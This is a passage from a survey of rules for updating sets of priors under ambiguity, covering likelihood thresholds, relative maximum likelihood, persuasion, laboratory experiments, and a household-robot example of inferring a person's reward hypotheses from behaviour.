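| Forecaster | Grow | Constant | Shrink | Probability of the news | Constant, given the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 4/5 |
| Second | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 10/12 | 4/5 |
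| Third | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 11/12 | 4/11 |

Under maximum-likelihood updating she keeps only the third forecaster, although the second did nearly as well, while under full Bayesian updating she keeps even the first. With a threshold of 1/2, she keeps any forecaster whose likelihood is at least 5.5/12, which excludes only the first.

But removing the first forecaster changes none of her choices, because the first and second forecasters agree exactly once growth is ruled out. The probability of a constant economy still runs from 4/11 to 4/5. The threshold has no effect until it exceeds 10/11 and excludes the second forecaster too, so an observer could not tell from her choices whether it is 0 or 0.9. Kovach's uniqueness result puts the upper end of this range of indistinguishable thresholds at the ratio of the lowest likelihood to the highest, here 5/11, but his own example shows that the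 range can extend further.

### Half of the axiom of Pires

Pires's axiom A9 links preferences before and after the news in both directions, and Kovach keeps only one of them. If the agent finds "f on E, y otherwise" at least as good as y before learning E, it must find f at least as good as y afterward. So the agent can become more optimistic by dropping priors, but not more pessimistic by adding distributions that don't come from updating any of its priors.

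A second axiom limits which priors the agent may drop. If the agent keeps the updated version of one prior, it must also keep the updated version of every prior under which the news was at least as likely. For example, a saver who still listens to the second forecaster must also listen to the third. An observer can find out which distributions are in the agent's set, before and after the news, by offering to replace acts with their average payoffs at fixed odds on the states. A maxmin agent is willing to accept this offer for every act exactly when the odds match a distribution in its set, because it never values an act above its expected utility under any of those distributions.

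Kovach proves that a maxmin agent that satisfies consequentialism obeys both axioms exactly when it uses a likelihood threshold. The threshold may vary between events unless a stronger version of the second axiom holds.

An agent whose beliefs lie between the two extremes can still make a choice that no agent at either extreme would make. In another of Kovach's examples, an urn holds red, blue and yellow balls, and the set of priors consists of three priors and their averages. The agent again learns that the ball is not yellow.

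| Prior | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of the news | Red, given the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1/2 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3/4 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1/4 |

The probability of red ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 under full Bayesian updating and is exactly 0.5 under maximum likelihood. A threshold of 1/2 drops R but keeps Q, so the probability ranges from 0.30 to 0.75. Suppose each agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 on red and one that pays 1.1 on blue. The full Bayesian agent values them at 0.25 and 0.275, and the maximum-likelihood agent at 0.50 and 0.55, so both choose blue. The agent with the threshold values them at 0.30 and 0.275 and chooses red.

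### Shrinking the whole set

Cheng's relative maximum-likelihood rule shifts the set of priors C towards C*(E), the priors in C that give the observed event E the highest probability. The agent averages each prior in C*(E) with each prior in C, using weights α and 1 - α, and then applies Bayes' rule to every average. When α = 0 the set stays at C, which gives full Bayesian updating, and when α = 1 it shrinks to C*(E), which gives maximum-likelihood updating.

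In Ellsberg's urn, α = 1/2 raises the lowest value of b from 0 to 1/3, so after "not yellow" the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1/2. With a threshold of 1/2, it ranged from 1/3 to 2/3. The two rules differ only in scale in this urn, since any α gives the same result as a threshold of (1 + 2α)/3.

The rules give different ranges in Kovach's red, blue and yellow urn, where the priors differ in more than one direction. P is the only likeliest prior. With α = 1/2, every prior moves halfway towards P, and the updated probability of red runs from 11/26 to 21/34, or about 0.42 to 0.62. Only a threshold of 13/18 gives the same lower end, but it leaves the upper end at 0.75 because Q still meets it. No α gives the threshold's range, because any α above 0 moves both ends inward.

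Kovach objects that the relative rule here excludes Q, which gave the news a probability of 0.80, but keeps the midpoint of P and R, which gave it only 0.65. Cheng replies that the rule takes account of the shape of the initial set as well as likelihood, which might suit an agent that takes that set very seriously. The objection seems right if the reason for dropping a prior is that it predicted badly, so the case for the relative rule has to rest on its axioms.

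The first of these, CR-UO, loosens both A9 and the axiom for maximum likelihood. If f is worth y given E, then "f on E, y otherwise" may be worth less than y before E is learned, but not more. "f on E" may also be better than "y on E", but not worse, when both acts pay the same sufficiently good amount outside E. Cheng shows that CR-UO holds exactly when the agent's updated beliefs come from some set between C*(E) and C.

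The second axiom, DC-CS, determines which set. If two acts are equally good beforehand when the states outside E yield the first act's conditional value, and also when those states yield something sufficiently good, DC-CS requires the agent to find them equally good given E. The table shows this test on the same urn.

| Bet | Before, yellow pays 0.42 | Before, yellow pays 2 | After, α = 1/2 | After, threshold 13/18 |
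|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on red, 0 on blue | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.17 on red, 0.83 on blue | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The relative rule passes and the threshold fails. Under the relative rule, the conditional value t of an act f solves

0 = α × [minimum over p in C*(E) of S(p)] + (1 - α) × [minimum over p in C of S(p)],

where S(p) is the sum over s in E of p(s)(u(f(s)) - t). The second minimum on its own gives Walley's generalised Bayes rule. The two minima are separate because the rule averages every likeliest prior with every member of C, and each minimum corresponds to one of the two comparisons made beforehand. Two acts that match in both comparisons must therefore have the same conditional value. A further axiom keeps α the same for every event.

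It is hard to say why an agent should want to satisfy DC-CS except to get this formula. The threshold's axiom about better predictors is more obviously appealing.

### Beliefs held with different confidence

Hill gives the agent a nested family of sets of priors instead of a single set. A larger set supports fewer conclusions, but the agent holds them with more confidence. The agent uses a larger set when more is at stake.

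When the agent learns E, it keeps the priors in each set that assign E at least a minimum probability and updates them by Bayes' rule. The minimum is lower for larger sets. If no prior in a set meets it, the agent abandons the beliefs it held at that level and falls back on the next larger set. The main axiom requires that if learning E leaves all the agent's conditional judgements intact at one level of stakes, it also does so at every higher level.

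In Hill's example, an investor knows only that each patient who takes a new drug has the same unknown chance of recovery, independently of the others. Of 100 patients, 75 recover. Full Bayesian updating still allows the next patient's chance of recovery to be anything from 0 to 1. Maximum likelihood puts it at exactly 0.75, and would also have given a single value after only four patients.

Hill's investor can be highly confident that the cure rate is at least 0.25 and less confident that it is at least 0.60. Compared with a rate of 0.75, a rate of 0.60 makes the result about 146 times less probable, and a rate of 0.25 makes it more than 10^23 times less probable. The investor might rely on the 0.60 figure for a modest stake but not for one that could ruin the firm.

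Without the assumption that patients share one cure rate, the investor is back in total ignorance, where no minimum probability helps. Hill's framework can handle this case by using the largest set of priors for total ignorance and a smaller set for the shared cure rate. The investor can then learn when making ordinary decisions and remains ignorant only for the most serious ones.

The minimum probabilities are absolute, so an agent can also recognise that all the priors in a set predicted badly. In another example, the results of 10,000 patients alternate perfectly between success and failure. A Bayesian who is certain that the results are independent still gives the next patient about a 1/2 chance of success. If an agent had little confidence in independence, Hill's rule lets it give up that belief and become less precise. A threshold or a shift towards C*(E) can't have this effect, because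 some prior in the set will always have predicted best, even if it predicted badly.

Almost any detailed record of 10,000 patients is extremely improbable, so an absolute minimum likelihood has to fall as the record becomes more detailed. Hill allows the minimum to vary with the event, and remarks that comparing likelihood ratios seems more reasonable when the same standard must apply to different events.

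### One prior and an unclear signal

In *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, Tang (2020) considers an agent that has a single prior over the states but doesn't know how to interpret a signal about them. Under the conditional maximum-likelihood (CML) rule, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each state by the highest probability that any interpretation gives the signal in that state. It then rescales the results to sum to one.

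Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. A message reports the toss correctly if the ball is red and incorrectly if it is blue. After the message "tails", the probability that the coin landed tails ranges from 0 to 1 under both full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating, as the probability of heads did in the puzzle of the boxer and the wrestler. CML uses the highest probability the message could have had given each outcome. This is 1 if the coin landed tails (when all the balls are red) and also 1 if it landed heads (when all are blue), so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. CML always produces a single distribution, so it never causes dilation.

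CML does this by assuming a different interpretation in each state, and the result can contradict every prior. In one of Tang's examples with three states, every prior gives the first state a probability of 4/9 after the signal, but CML gives it 1/3, so CML isn't strictly an intermediate rule. It also exposes the prisoner Adam to the same sure loss as maximum likelihood. The guard could have been certain to say "Ben" if Adam had the pardon, and was certain to say it if Carl had it, so CML raises Adam's chance from 1/3 to 1/2 after "Ben". It does the same after "Carl".

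CML has the advantage that the order of independent signals makes no difference. Tang's distinctive axiom applies to an act that has the same value before and after a signal. If the act's payoff improves in one combination of state and signal, its value after the signal must rise by at least as much as its value before. This seems reasonable because the signal has ruled out the combinations in which the improvement would not matter. But Tang shows that no acceptable rule can satisfy the axiom in general when the probabilities of the states are themselves ambiguous, as they are in Ellsberg's urn.

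Suleymanov's (2025) robust maximum-likelihood model also starts from one distribution. The agent ranks acts by a benchmark prior until news arrives. It then selects a prior that made the news most probable, from a wider set it considers plausible, and updates that prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose the benchmark gives each colour in Ellsberg's urn a probability of 1/3 and the plausible set is the full range of b. Before any news, the agent makes the same choices as a Bayesian with the same benchmark. After "not yellow", the agent gives black a probability of 2/3, while the Bayesian gives it 1/2.

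### Persuading a receiver

The choice of rule matters a lot when someone else designs the signal. Cheng takes an example from *Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) by Beauchêne, Li and Li. The state is low or high with equal probability, and a sender commits to a way of generating messages before a receiver acts.

| Receiver's action | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff, low state | Receiver's payoff, high state |
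|---|---|---|---|
| Low | -1 | 3 | -1 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| High | 1 | -1 | 3 |

The receiver takes the middle action when the probability of the high state is between 1/4 and 3/4. With ordinary messages, the sender does best by moving that probability to 3/4 half the time and to 1/4 the other half. This earns the sender 1/2 on average if the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour.

The ambiguous scheme uses two devices, and nobody knows which one is operating. Both send a "high" message that puts the probability of the high state at 3/4. Each also has two low messages, one that proves the state is low and one that puts the probability of the high state at 1/4, but the devices swap which message means which. After either low message, a full Bayesian receiver's probability of the high state ranges from 0 to 1/4. The low action's worst case is 2, no better than the middle action's,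 so the receiver takes the middle action. The sender can therefore very often send the message that proves the state is low without the receiver taking the low action, and the sender's payoff approaches 2/3.

But at that point, a low message almost certainly came from the device that uses it as proof. Under Cheng's rule with any α above 0, the receiver's highest probability for the high state falls below 1/4, so the receiver takes the low action. The sender's payoff drops to about 1/3, less than it gets from ordinary messages. Cheng restores the gain by adjusting the frequencies so that each low message has a probability of 1/5 under both devices. The receiver then can't use likelihood to choose between the devices, and the sender gets 3/5 whatever the value of α.

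The collapse is sudden partly because the full Bayesian receiver in the example was exactly indifferent. A sender who expected a small α could make the less conclusive message slightly more favourable and lose little. A small threshold also reduces the sender's payoff less than a small α does. If the receiver's threshold is 0.1, the sender can let one device be ten times as likely as the other to produce a given low message and still earn about 0.66.

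A sender can also exploit receivers who do discard priors. Tang proves that, under a mild condition on the receiver's actions, a designer facing a CML receiver can come as close as desired to the best payoff in every state. For example, suppose the same game has 1,000 messages and 1,000 devices. Each device has its own message, which it sends with probability 0.04 in the high state and 0.01 in the low state, and it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other messages. Whatever message arrives, a CML receiver compares 0.04 with 0.01, assigns the high state probability 4/5 and takes the high action. The sender always gets 1. The receiver averages 1 but could get 2 by ignoring the messages.

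A maximum-likelihood receiver makes the same mistake, because the device that favours a message is always its most likely source. A receiver with a threshold of 1/2, or with α = 1/2, makes it too. The full Bayesian receiver also considers the other devices, under which the message carries almost no information, and takes the middle action.

### Where a threshold could come from

The axioms allow a threshold of 0.01 as well as one of 0.99, but statistics provides one way to choose. With a large sample and one unknown proportion, keeping every value whose likelihood is at least 0.15 of the highest gives roughly the usual 95% confidence interval. The threshold then reflects how often the agent is willing to exclude the true value, and Hill compares the minimum probabilities in his rule to significance levels. But 95% is itself a convention, so the agent still has to choose a number.

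Hill would make the threshold depend on the stakes, which at least gives a reason to be stricter in one case than in another. But the threshold then no longer describes only what the agent has learnt. Kovach proves that, for two agents with the same initial preferences, having a higher threshold amounts to being less averse to ambiguity after the news, apart from thresholds that don't affect choice. An observer who sees someone refuse a large bet can't easily tell whether that person has drawn a weak conclusion from the evidence or is cautious about acting on a strong one.

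A threshold could also depend on how the news came about. Kovach suggests a lower one for a less reliable source. A lower threshold may also make sense when there are many rival explanations, as in the example of the thousand devices. There, one explanation was bound to fit any message about 25 times better than the others did, and a threshold below 1/26 would have kept all the explanations. The same 25-to-1 ratio between two explanations, both fixed in advance and neither designed by an interested party, would be good evidence for the one that fits better.

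## How people update in experiments

After the announcement "not yellow" in Ellsberg's urn, an agent that updates every prior bets on red, and an agent that keeps only the priors that made the announcement most likely bets on black. An experimenter can therefore test the two rules by adding one question to Ellsberg's pair. Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues did this in *An Experimental Study of Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1999), at the suggestion of the economist David Kreps. They remarked that, until then, theorists could judge the axioms behind the rules only by introspection. An experiment can show whether people follow an axiom, which leaves open whether they should follow it.

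### A third question about Ellsberg's urn

The subjects were 106 economics undergraduates with no background in decision theory. The researchers interviewed 44 of them individually and had the other 62 answer in writing. The urn held 30 red balls and 60 that were blue or yellow, with blue in place of black. Each subject chose between a bet on red and a bet on blue, and then between a bet on red-or-yellow and a bet on blue-or-yellow. For the third question, the subject learnt that someone had already drawn the ball and that it was not yellow, and chose again between red and blue. The prize was always a hypothetical 1,000 French francs. Subjects could also say that they were indifferent or unable to choose.

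Cohen and colleagues assumed that a subject's range for the proportion of blue balls is centred on 1/3. If the range runs from 1/6 to 1/2, a subject who updates every prior would value red at 0.40 and blue at 0.33, while one who keeps only the most likely prior would value them at 0.40 and 0.60. The first subject should therefore choose red and the second blue. These predictions are the same for any other width, so Cohen and colleagues didn't need to know how wide the range is.

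Seventy subjects were ambiguity averse in the first two questions. The researchers added six others whose answers were also consistent with a set of priors. Four of these six preferred the bets with unknown odds.

| Sample | Subjects | Fit full Bayesian | Fit maximum likelihood | Fit neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 33 | 19 | 12 | 2 |
| Written answers | 43 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 76 | 42 (55%) | 22 (29%) | 12 (16%) |

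Full Bayesian updating did nearly twice as well as the maximum-likelihood rule, which two of the four researchers, Gilboa and Schmeidler, had axiomatized. The researchers were cautious about the result. The ten subjects in the written sample who fitted neither rule had said they were indifferent or couldn't choose, perhaps because they had no interviewer to ask when the question confused them. The researchers also thought that the better rule might depend on the kind of news. Following Dubois and Prade, they associated full Bayesian updating with focusing on the case at hand and maximum likelihood with revising beliefs about the urn. Their third question was not purely one or the other, but may have been closer to focusing.

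An ambiguity-averse subject's range of probabilities for blue must extend above 1/3, so the likeliest prior always makes blue the better bet, and a choice of red is evidence against maximum likelihood. A choice of blue is weaker evidence for maximum likelihood, because full Bayesian updating can also lead to blue if the range isn't centred on 1/3. For example, a subject whose range runs from 0.3 to 0.6 makes both of Ellsberg's choices, but values red at 0.36 and blue at 0.47 after updating every prior.

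A choice of red doesn't show that someone uses full Bayesian updating either. With the full range of compositions, someone who applies a likelihood threshold below 1/2, or Cheng's relative rule with α below 1/4, also chooses red. A long run of draws without yellow would distinguish these people from full Bayesians, because only full Bayesians would still value the bet on blue at 0.

### Keeping to the plan

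The 42 subjects who chose red may instead have kept to their earlier choice, since all of them had also chosen red in the first question. A dynamically consistent person, who carries out the plan that was best beforehand, would do the same. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, added a fourth question to tell the two groups apart.

In one experiment, a bucket held 10 yellow table tennis balls and 20 that were blue or green. Subjects chose whether to bet on yellow or blue, and whether to bet on yellow-or-green or blue-or-green. They then made both choices again, supposing that the ball was not green. A consequentialist subject ignores what green would have paid, and so must favour the same colour, yellow or blue, in both of the later choices. But an ambiguity-averse subject who is dynamically consistent will again choose yellow in the first and blue-or-green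 in the second.

The experimenters paid €4 for each winning bet. They asked each of the 90 subjects to rate how strongly they liked their chosen bet, from 0 to 5, instead of letting them declare indifference. They dropped the six subjects who gave a 0.

| Later choices satisfy | Ambiguity-averse subjects | All subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 44 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | 6 |
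| Both | Impossible | 21 |
| Neither | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 46 | 84 |

Overall, 77% of the subjects were consequentialist and 32% were dynamically consistent. Random choices would have produced 50% and 25%, so the design accounts for only part of the difference. Among ambiguity-averse subjects, the shares were 76% and 13%.

The table also shows that 11 of the 32 subjects whose first two answers looked Bayesian went on to violate consequentialism, dynamic consistency or both. Judging by Ellsberg's two questions alone therefore overstates how many people have a single prior and update it by Bayes' rule.

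Of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects who were consequentialist but not dynamically consistent, 29 (83%) chose as full Bayesian updating predicts and six (17%) as maximum likelihood predicts. The drawing procedure undermines this apparent support for full Bayesian updating, which looks stronger than what Cohen and colleagues had found. The instructions said that if the first ball was green, the experimenters would keep drawing until they got one that wasn't, so a ball that wasn't green was certain to turn up eventually, whatever the bucket contained. A maximum-likelihood agent who took this into account would keep every prior and choose yellow, as a full Bayesian would. Dominiak and colleagues themselves say that learning the ball wasn't green gave no information about the bucket's composition.

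These subjects were also only asked to imagine the news. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment in which 157 subjects received real information. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Each colour had as many odd cards as even ones. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and one if it was even. They could hedge by choosing blue for odd and yellow for even, which wins on exactly 67 cards whatever the mix. The experimenters then revealed whether the number was odd or even, and subjects chose a colour again.

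Learning that the card is odd removes the hedge, because a bet on blue now wins on an unknown number of the 100 odd cards, while a bet on red wins on 33. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who had chosen a hedge, 17 switched to red and four kept to their plan.

Across all subjects, 73% were consequentialist and 66% were dynamically consistent. The second figure includes people who chose red for both odd and even and then stayed with red, though their choices don't test dynamic consistency. Excluding them lowers the figure to 39%. Bleichrodt and colleagues compare their results with the journal version of the earlier experiment, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in which 73% were consequentialist and 32% were dynamically consistent. Among ambiguity-averse subjects, 18% were dynamically consistent after the exclusion, compared with 14.5% in the earlier experiment.

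More than a quarter of the subjects chose red for both, which was also a small mistake. It wins on 66 cards and the hedge wins on 67, at an expected cost of 5 cents. Their choice doesn't show that people ought to accept a lower chance of the same prize. Similarly, the 17 subjects who abandoned their hedge are evidence that people break such plans, but not that doing so is reasonable.

The experiment can't distinguish full Bayesian from maximum-likelihood updating. Half the cards were odd under every possible composition, so the news was equally probable under every prior. Both rules therefore keep all the priors and predict the same switch to red.

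### Sources of unknown accuracy

People often know the odds of what they are betting on but not how much to trust a report about it. In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, Liang (2025) compared subjects' reactions to a source whose accuracy might be high or low with their reactions to one of medium accuracy.

Cheng analyses this design with a bet that pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second. The agent knows the probability of each state. A source reports one of the states, and its accuracy, the probability that the report is correct, takes one of two values, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent's set of priors contains every mixture of the two possibilities. For someone holding the bet, a report of the first state is good news and a report of the second is bad news.

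Suppose the accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.5, so the source of average accuracy is right 70% of the time. The table gives the value of the bet after each report.

| Prior probability of winning | News | Full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood | Source of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Good | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | Bad | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Good | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | Bad | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
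| 0.3 | Good | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | Bad | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The two rules differ only in the first two rows. When the agent expects to win, an accurate source would probably report good news, so an agent using maximum likelihood attributes good news to the accurate source and bad news to the inaccurate one, and both attributions favour the bet. When the agent expects to lose, good news is more likely to come from the inaccurate source and bad news from the accurate one. Those are also the worst cases for the bet, so an agent that keeps only the most likely prior values the bet the same as one that keeps them all. With even odds, each report is equally likely under both accuracies, so maximum likelihood discards nothing. An experiment on this bet therefore can't show which rule people follow if it uses only priors of 1/2 or less.

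Liang's subjects also faced priors above 1/2. With these priors, they valued the bet less after good news than they did under the average source, and more after bad news. Neither extreme rule fits this pattern, because full Bayesian updating gives a lower value than the average source after both reports, and maximum likelihood gives a higher one after both.

Cheng's relative rule, which shifts the set towards the likeliest priors by a fraction α, doesn't fit this pattern either if α is fixed. After good news, the agent gives the accurate source a weight of at least α, and the bet's worst case is a weight of α. After bad news, the agent gives the accurate source a weight of at most 1 - α, and the worst case is a weight of 1 - α. The average source corresponds to a weight of 1/2. The agent therefore values the bet below the average source's value after good news only if α is less than 1/2,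 and above it after bad news only if α is more than 1/2.

| α | Value after good news | Value after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Source of average accuracy | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Liang's pattern combines the first column of the first row with the second column of the second. Cheng accommodates it by letting the rule's α differ between events, and reports that this version also fits all but one of the comparisons at other priors. Cheng reaches the same conclusion by comparing each subject's own answers, so the pattern doesn't just come from averaging over people who follow different rules. But an α that can change with every piece of news will fit more data whether or not people are discarding priors, and the axioms don't explain why people would discard more of them after bad news.

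A likelihood threshold that stays the same across reports can reproduce the pattern, but only if it falls in a narrow range. In the example, any threshold between 0.84 and 0.88 keeps the average source after good news and excludes it after bad news. It would be a coincidence if subjects' thresholds fell in that range.

In Liang's simpler description, subjects react less to sources of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news is good. With a favourable prior, the value they place on the bet rises less after good news and falls less after bad news. Liang attributes this to people being both insensitive and averse to uncertainty about accuracy. Aversion lowers the value of the bet after either report, so it further weakens the reaction to good news and partly offsets the weak reaction to bad news. Liang found the same pattern in how stock prices respond to earnings forecasts by analysts with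 no track record.

Tang's conditional maximum-likelihood rule, which uses the most favourable accuracy separately for each state, also produces a weak reaction. In the example, it gives 0.81 after good news and 0.56 after bad news. Both reactions are weaker than those to a source of average accuracy, as in the experiments, and the rule has no parameter to adjust. But under this rule either report favours the reported state by 1.8 to 1, so it can't explain why good news has less effect than bad, and Tang claims only a partial fit.

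In an earlier version of the study, Liang also reported that subjects' reactions to uncertain accuracy were uncorrelated with how they valued bets with uncertain odds. One might expect a correlation, since a maxmin agent applies the same pessimism to both. The result is still consistent with the theory, because a person may have a wide set of priors for an urn and a narrow one for a source. But it means that experimenters can't use Ellsberg's questions to predict how someone will handle an unreliable report.

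### A message that may be false

Gong and Meng's puzzles raised the possibility of dilation, where the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the news is. In *Ambiguous information and dilation*, Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) tested whether people update this way. Their subjects bet on an urn with known odds and received a message about the outcome. The message was true or false depending on a draw from a second urn, whose composition was unknown.

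Tang's example of the coin toss and the unreliable message has the same structure. If an ambiguity-averse agent thinks the message is true with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, either message lowers the value of a bet on tails from 1/2 to 0.4. The two messages are equally likely under every composition of the second urn, so likelihood thresholds and the relative rule keep the whole set, as maximum likelihood does, and agree with full Bayesian updating. The test can therefore provide evidence against all these rules together, but it can't distinguish between them.

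Shishkin and Ortoleva found that ambiguity-averse subjects did not lower their valuations after receiving messages, while subjects who liked ambiguity raised theirs substantially. Subjects had sizable reactions to the messages when betting on urns with unknown odds, which makes it less likely that people ignored them.

The result for ambiguity-averse subjects is evidence against full Bayesian updating and every other rule that allows dilation in this case. Tang presents it as support for the conditional maximum-likelihood rule, which leaves the bet at 1/2. But that rule always produces a single distribution, so it would also leave the bet at 1/2 for people who like ambiguity, and it doesn't explain their behaviour. Full Bayesian updating does predict their behaviour if they judge a bet by its best case, because dilation raises the top of the range as well as lowering the bottom.

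A rule can also describe only some of the people in an experiment. Cheng mentions a 2021 experiment by Kathleen Ngangoué in which "a non-negligible group" updated by maximum likelihood, but gives no percentage. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, maximum-likelihood updaters made up 29% of the subjects whose answers could come from a set of priors. An economist who assumes that everyone in a market or audience uses full Bayesian updating will be wrong about many of them, and Cheng's persuasion example suggests that the error can be serious.

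## Which reward hypotheses each rule keeps after human behaviour is observed

A machine that acts on someone's behalf can infer what the person values from what they do. This evidence is imperfect because people with different values often do the same thing and everyone makes mistakes. A reward hypothesis is a possible account of what the person values, together with the behaviour it predicts. A machine that can't settle on one way to weight these hypotheses has a set of priors over them and needs a rule for updating the set.

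A state of the world now pairs one reward hypothesis with one course of behaviour, and the observed event is the behaviour. We assume that the learner has a correct model of the human and knows how probable each hypothesis makes each choice, so its priors differ only in the weights they give the hypotheses.

### Three hypotheses about an attic

Suppose the learner is a household robot helping someone with a full attic. It can clear the attic (the bold action) or just tidy it (the safe one). It sees the person throw out a box.

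| Hypothesis | Probability of throwing out a box | Clearing pays | Tidying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: wants the attic empty | 0.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 2: wants most things gone | 0.7 | 8 | 1 |
| 3: treasures the contents | 0.1 | -100 | 1 |

A Bayesian who began with equal weights would now give the hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4375 and 0.0625. Clearing the attic then has an expected value of 5 + 3.5 - 6.25 = 2.25, so this Bayesian would clear it.

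Now let C contain, for each hypothesis, a prior that gives it probability 1, together with all averages of these three priors. Under full Bayesian updating, the prior that gives hypothesis 3 probability 1 still does so after every box, because that hypothesis gives the observed behaviour a nonzero probability. After twenty boxes, the observed behaviour is more than 10^18 times as probable under hypothesis 1 as under hypothesis 3, yet the learner still values clearing at -100. It never drops any of the three hypotheses and always tidies.

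A learner that fixed its whole plan before watching would do the same, so the updating rule does not cause this. If hypothesis 3 is true, a plan that leads to clearing with probability q, and otherwise to tidying, has an expected value of 1 - 101q. Any plan that might lead to clearing therefore has a worst case below 1, the value of always tidying. With full Bayesian updating, the learner carries out the plan that is best under maxmin expected utility for this set, so a critic has to object to the set or to the maxmin criterion.

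Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the prior that assigns probability 1 to hypothesis 1, because the observation had its highest probability, 0.8, under that prior. Clearing is worth 10 under it, so the learner clears the attic after seeing one box thrown out. Dropping hypothesis 2 does little harm, since clearing is also the better choice under it, but dropping hypothesis 3 is dangerous because someone who treasures the contents still throws out a box one time in ten.

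If the learner waits and the person keeps the next box, the two choices together have probabilities of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.09 under the three hypotheses. Even if the learner selects again from the whole of C, which avoids the order dependence of selecting in steps, it switches to hypothesis 2 and clears the attic. Yet the two choices are only 2.3 times as probable under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 3, and the Bayesian with equal weights would value clearing at about -12.

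### Relative likelihood as plausibility

Dempster-Shafer conditioning gives an answer between these two. Its formula for plausibility is Pl(A|E) = Pl(A and E)/Pl(E). Take the plausibility of an event before the observation to be the highest probability that any prior in C gives it. The highest probability that a given hypothesis is true and the person throws out a box is the hypothesis's likelihood, which comes from the prior certain of that hypothesis. The highest probability of the person throwing out a box is 0.8. So

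plausibility of a hypothesis = its likelihood / the highest likelihood,

which gives 1, 0.875 and 0.125. A group of hypotheses is as plausible as its most plausible member.

Belief in an event is one minus the plausibility of its opposite. Belief in hypothesis 1 is therefore 1 - 0.875 = 0.125, and belief in "1 or 2" is 1 - 0.125 = 0.875. This means a mass of 0.125 on {1}, 0.75 on {1, 2} and 0.125 on {1, 2, 3}. Each set contributes the worst payoff in it, so clearing is worth

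0.125 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.125 × (-100) = -5.25,

and the learner tidies for now.

Maximum likelihood gave 10. The maximum-likelihood and Dempster-Shafer rules must agree when the set of priors is the core of a convex capacity, but the lowest probabilities over C do not form a convex capacity. Let A be the event that the person throws out a box and hypothesis 1 or 2 is true. Let B be the event that either hypothesis 1 is true and the person throws out a box, or hypothesis 2 is true and they keep it. A and B each have plausibility 0.8. Convexity would limit the plausibilities of "A or B" and "A and B" to a total of 1.6, but they are 1 and 0.8, which total 1.8.

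The lowest probabilities therefore do not form a belief function, which the Dempster-Shafer rule strictly requires. Dempster's method supplies one by using an auxiliary variable, as Cuzzolin (2026) explains in the survey *Statistical inference with belief functions*. In this example, the variable is a random number u between 0 and 1. The person throws out a box if u is at most 0.8 under hypothesis 1, 0.7 under hypothesis 2 and 0.1 under hypothesis 3, which reproduces the known probabilities. The value of u then determines which hypotheses are compatible with the observation.

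| Range of u | Hypotheses under which the person throws out a box | Mass before | Mass after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 to 1 | None | 0.2 | 0 |

The masses after conditioning are the same as before. Since this is a genuine belief function, maximum-likelihood updating of its core must also give -5.25. But the core includes priors that C does not. One of them gives the hypotheses weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Under it, the person throws out a box one time in three if hypothesis 1 is true and every time if hypothesis 2 or 3 is true. This prior makes the observation as probable as possible and gives clearing a value of -5.25. However, the learner knows that someone who treasures the contents seldom throws out a box. As in Cheng's three-state example, the Dempster-Shafer value depends on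 priors the learner has already excluded.

Denœux (2014), in *Likelihood-based belief function*, raises the related objection that, in Dempster's method, different auxiliary variables can produce the same probabilities of behaviour but different belief functions. For example, if the person's choice under each hypothesis depended on a separate random number, the plausibilities would be about 0.85, 0.74 and 0.11, and clearing would be worth -2.96. The learner could not determine from any observation which description to use.

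### Deriving the ratio from three principles

Shafer proposed relative likelihood as a measure of plausibility in his 1976 book, without a formal justification. Denœux supplied one that uses no auxiliary variable. It rests on three requirements:

- The belief function must depend on the observation only through the likelihoods.
- Combining it with a single prior by Dempster's rule must give the Bayesian posterior.
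- Among the belief functions that remain, the learner must choose the least informative.

When a learner combines a belief function with a single prior, each hypothesis gets a probability proportional to its prior weight times its plausibility, because every mass on a set that contains the hypothesis supports it. Bayes' rule uses likelihood in place of plausibility, so to match it, plausibility must be a constant times likelihood. No plausibility can exceed 1, so in the attic example the constant is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25.

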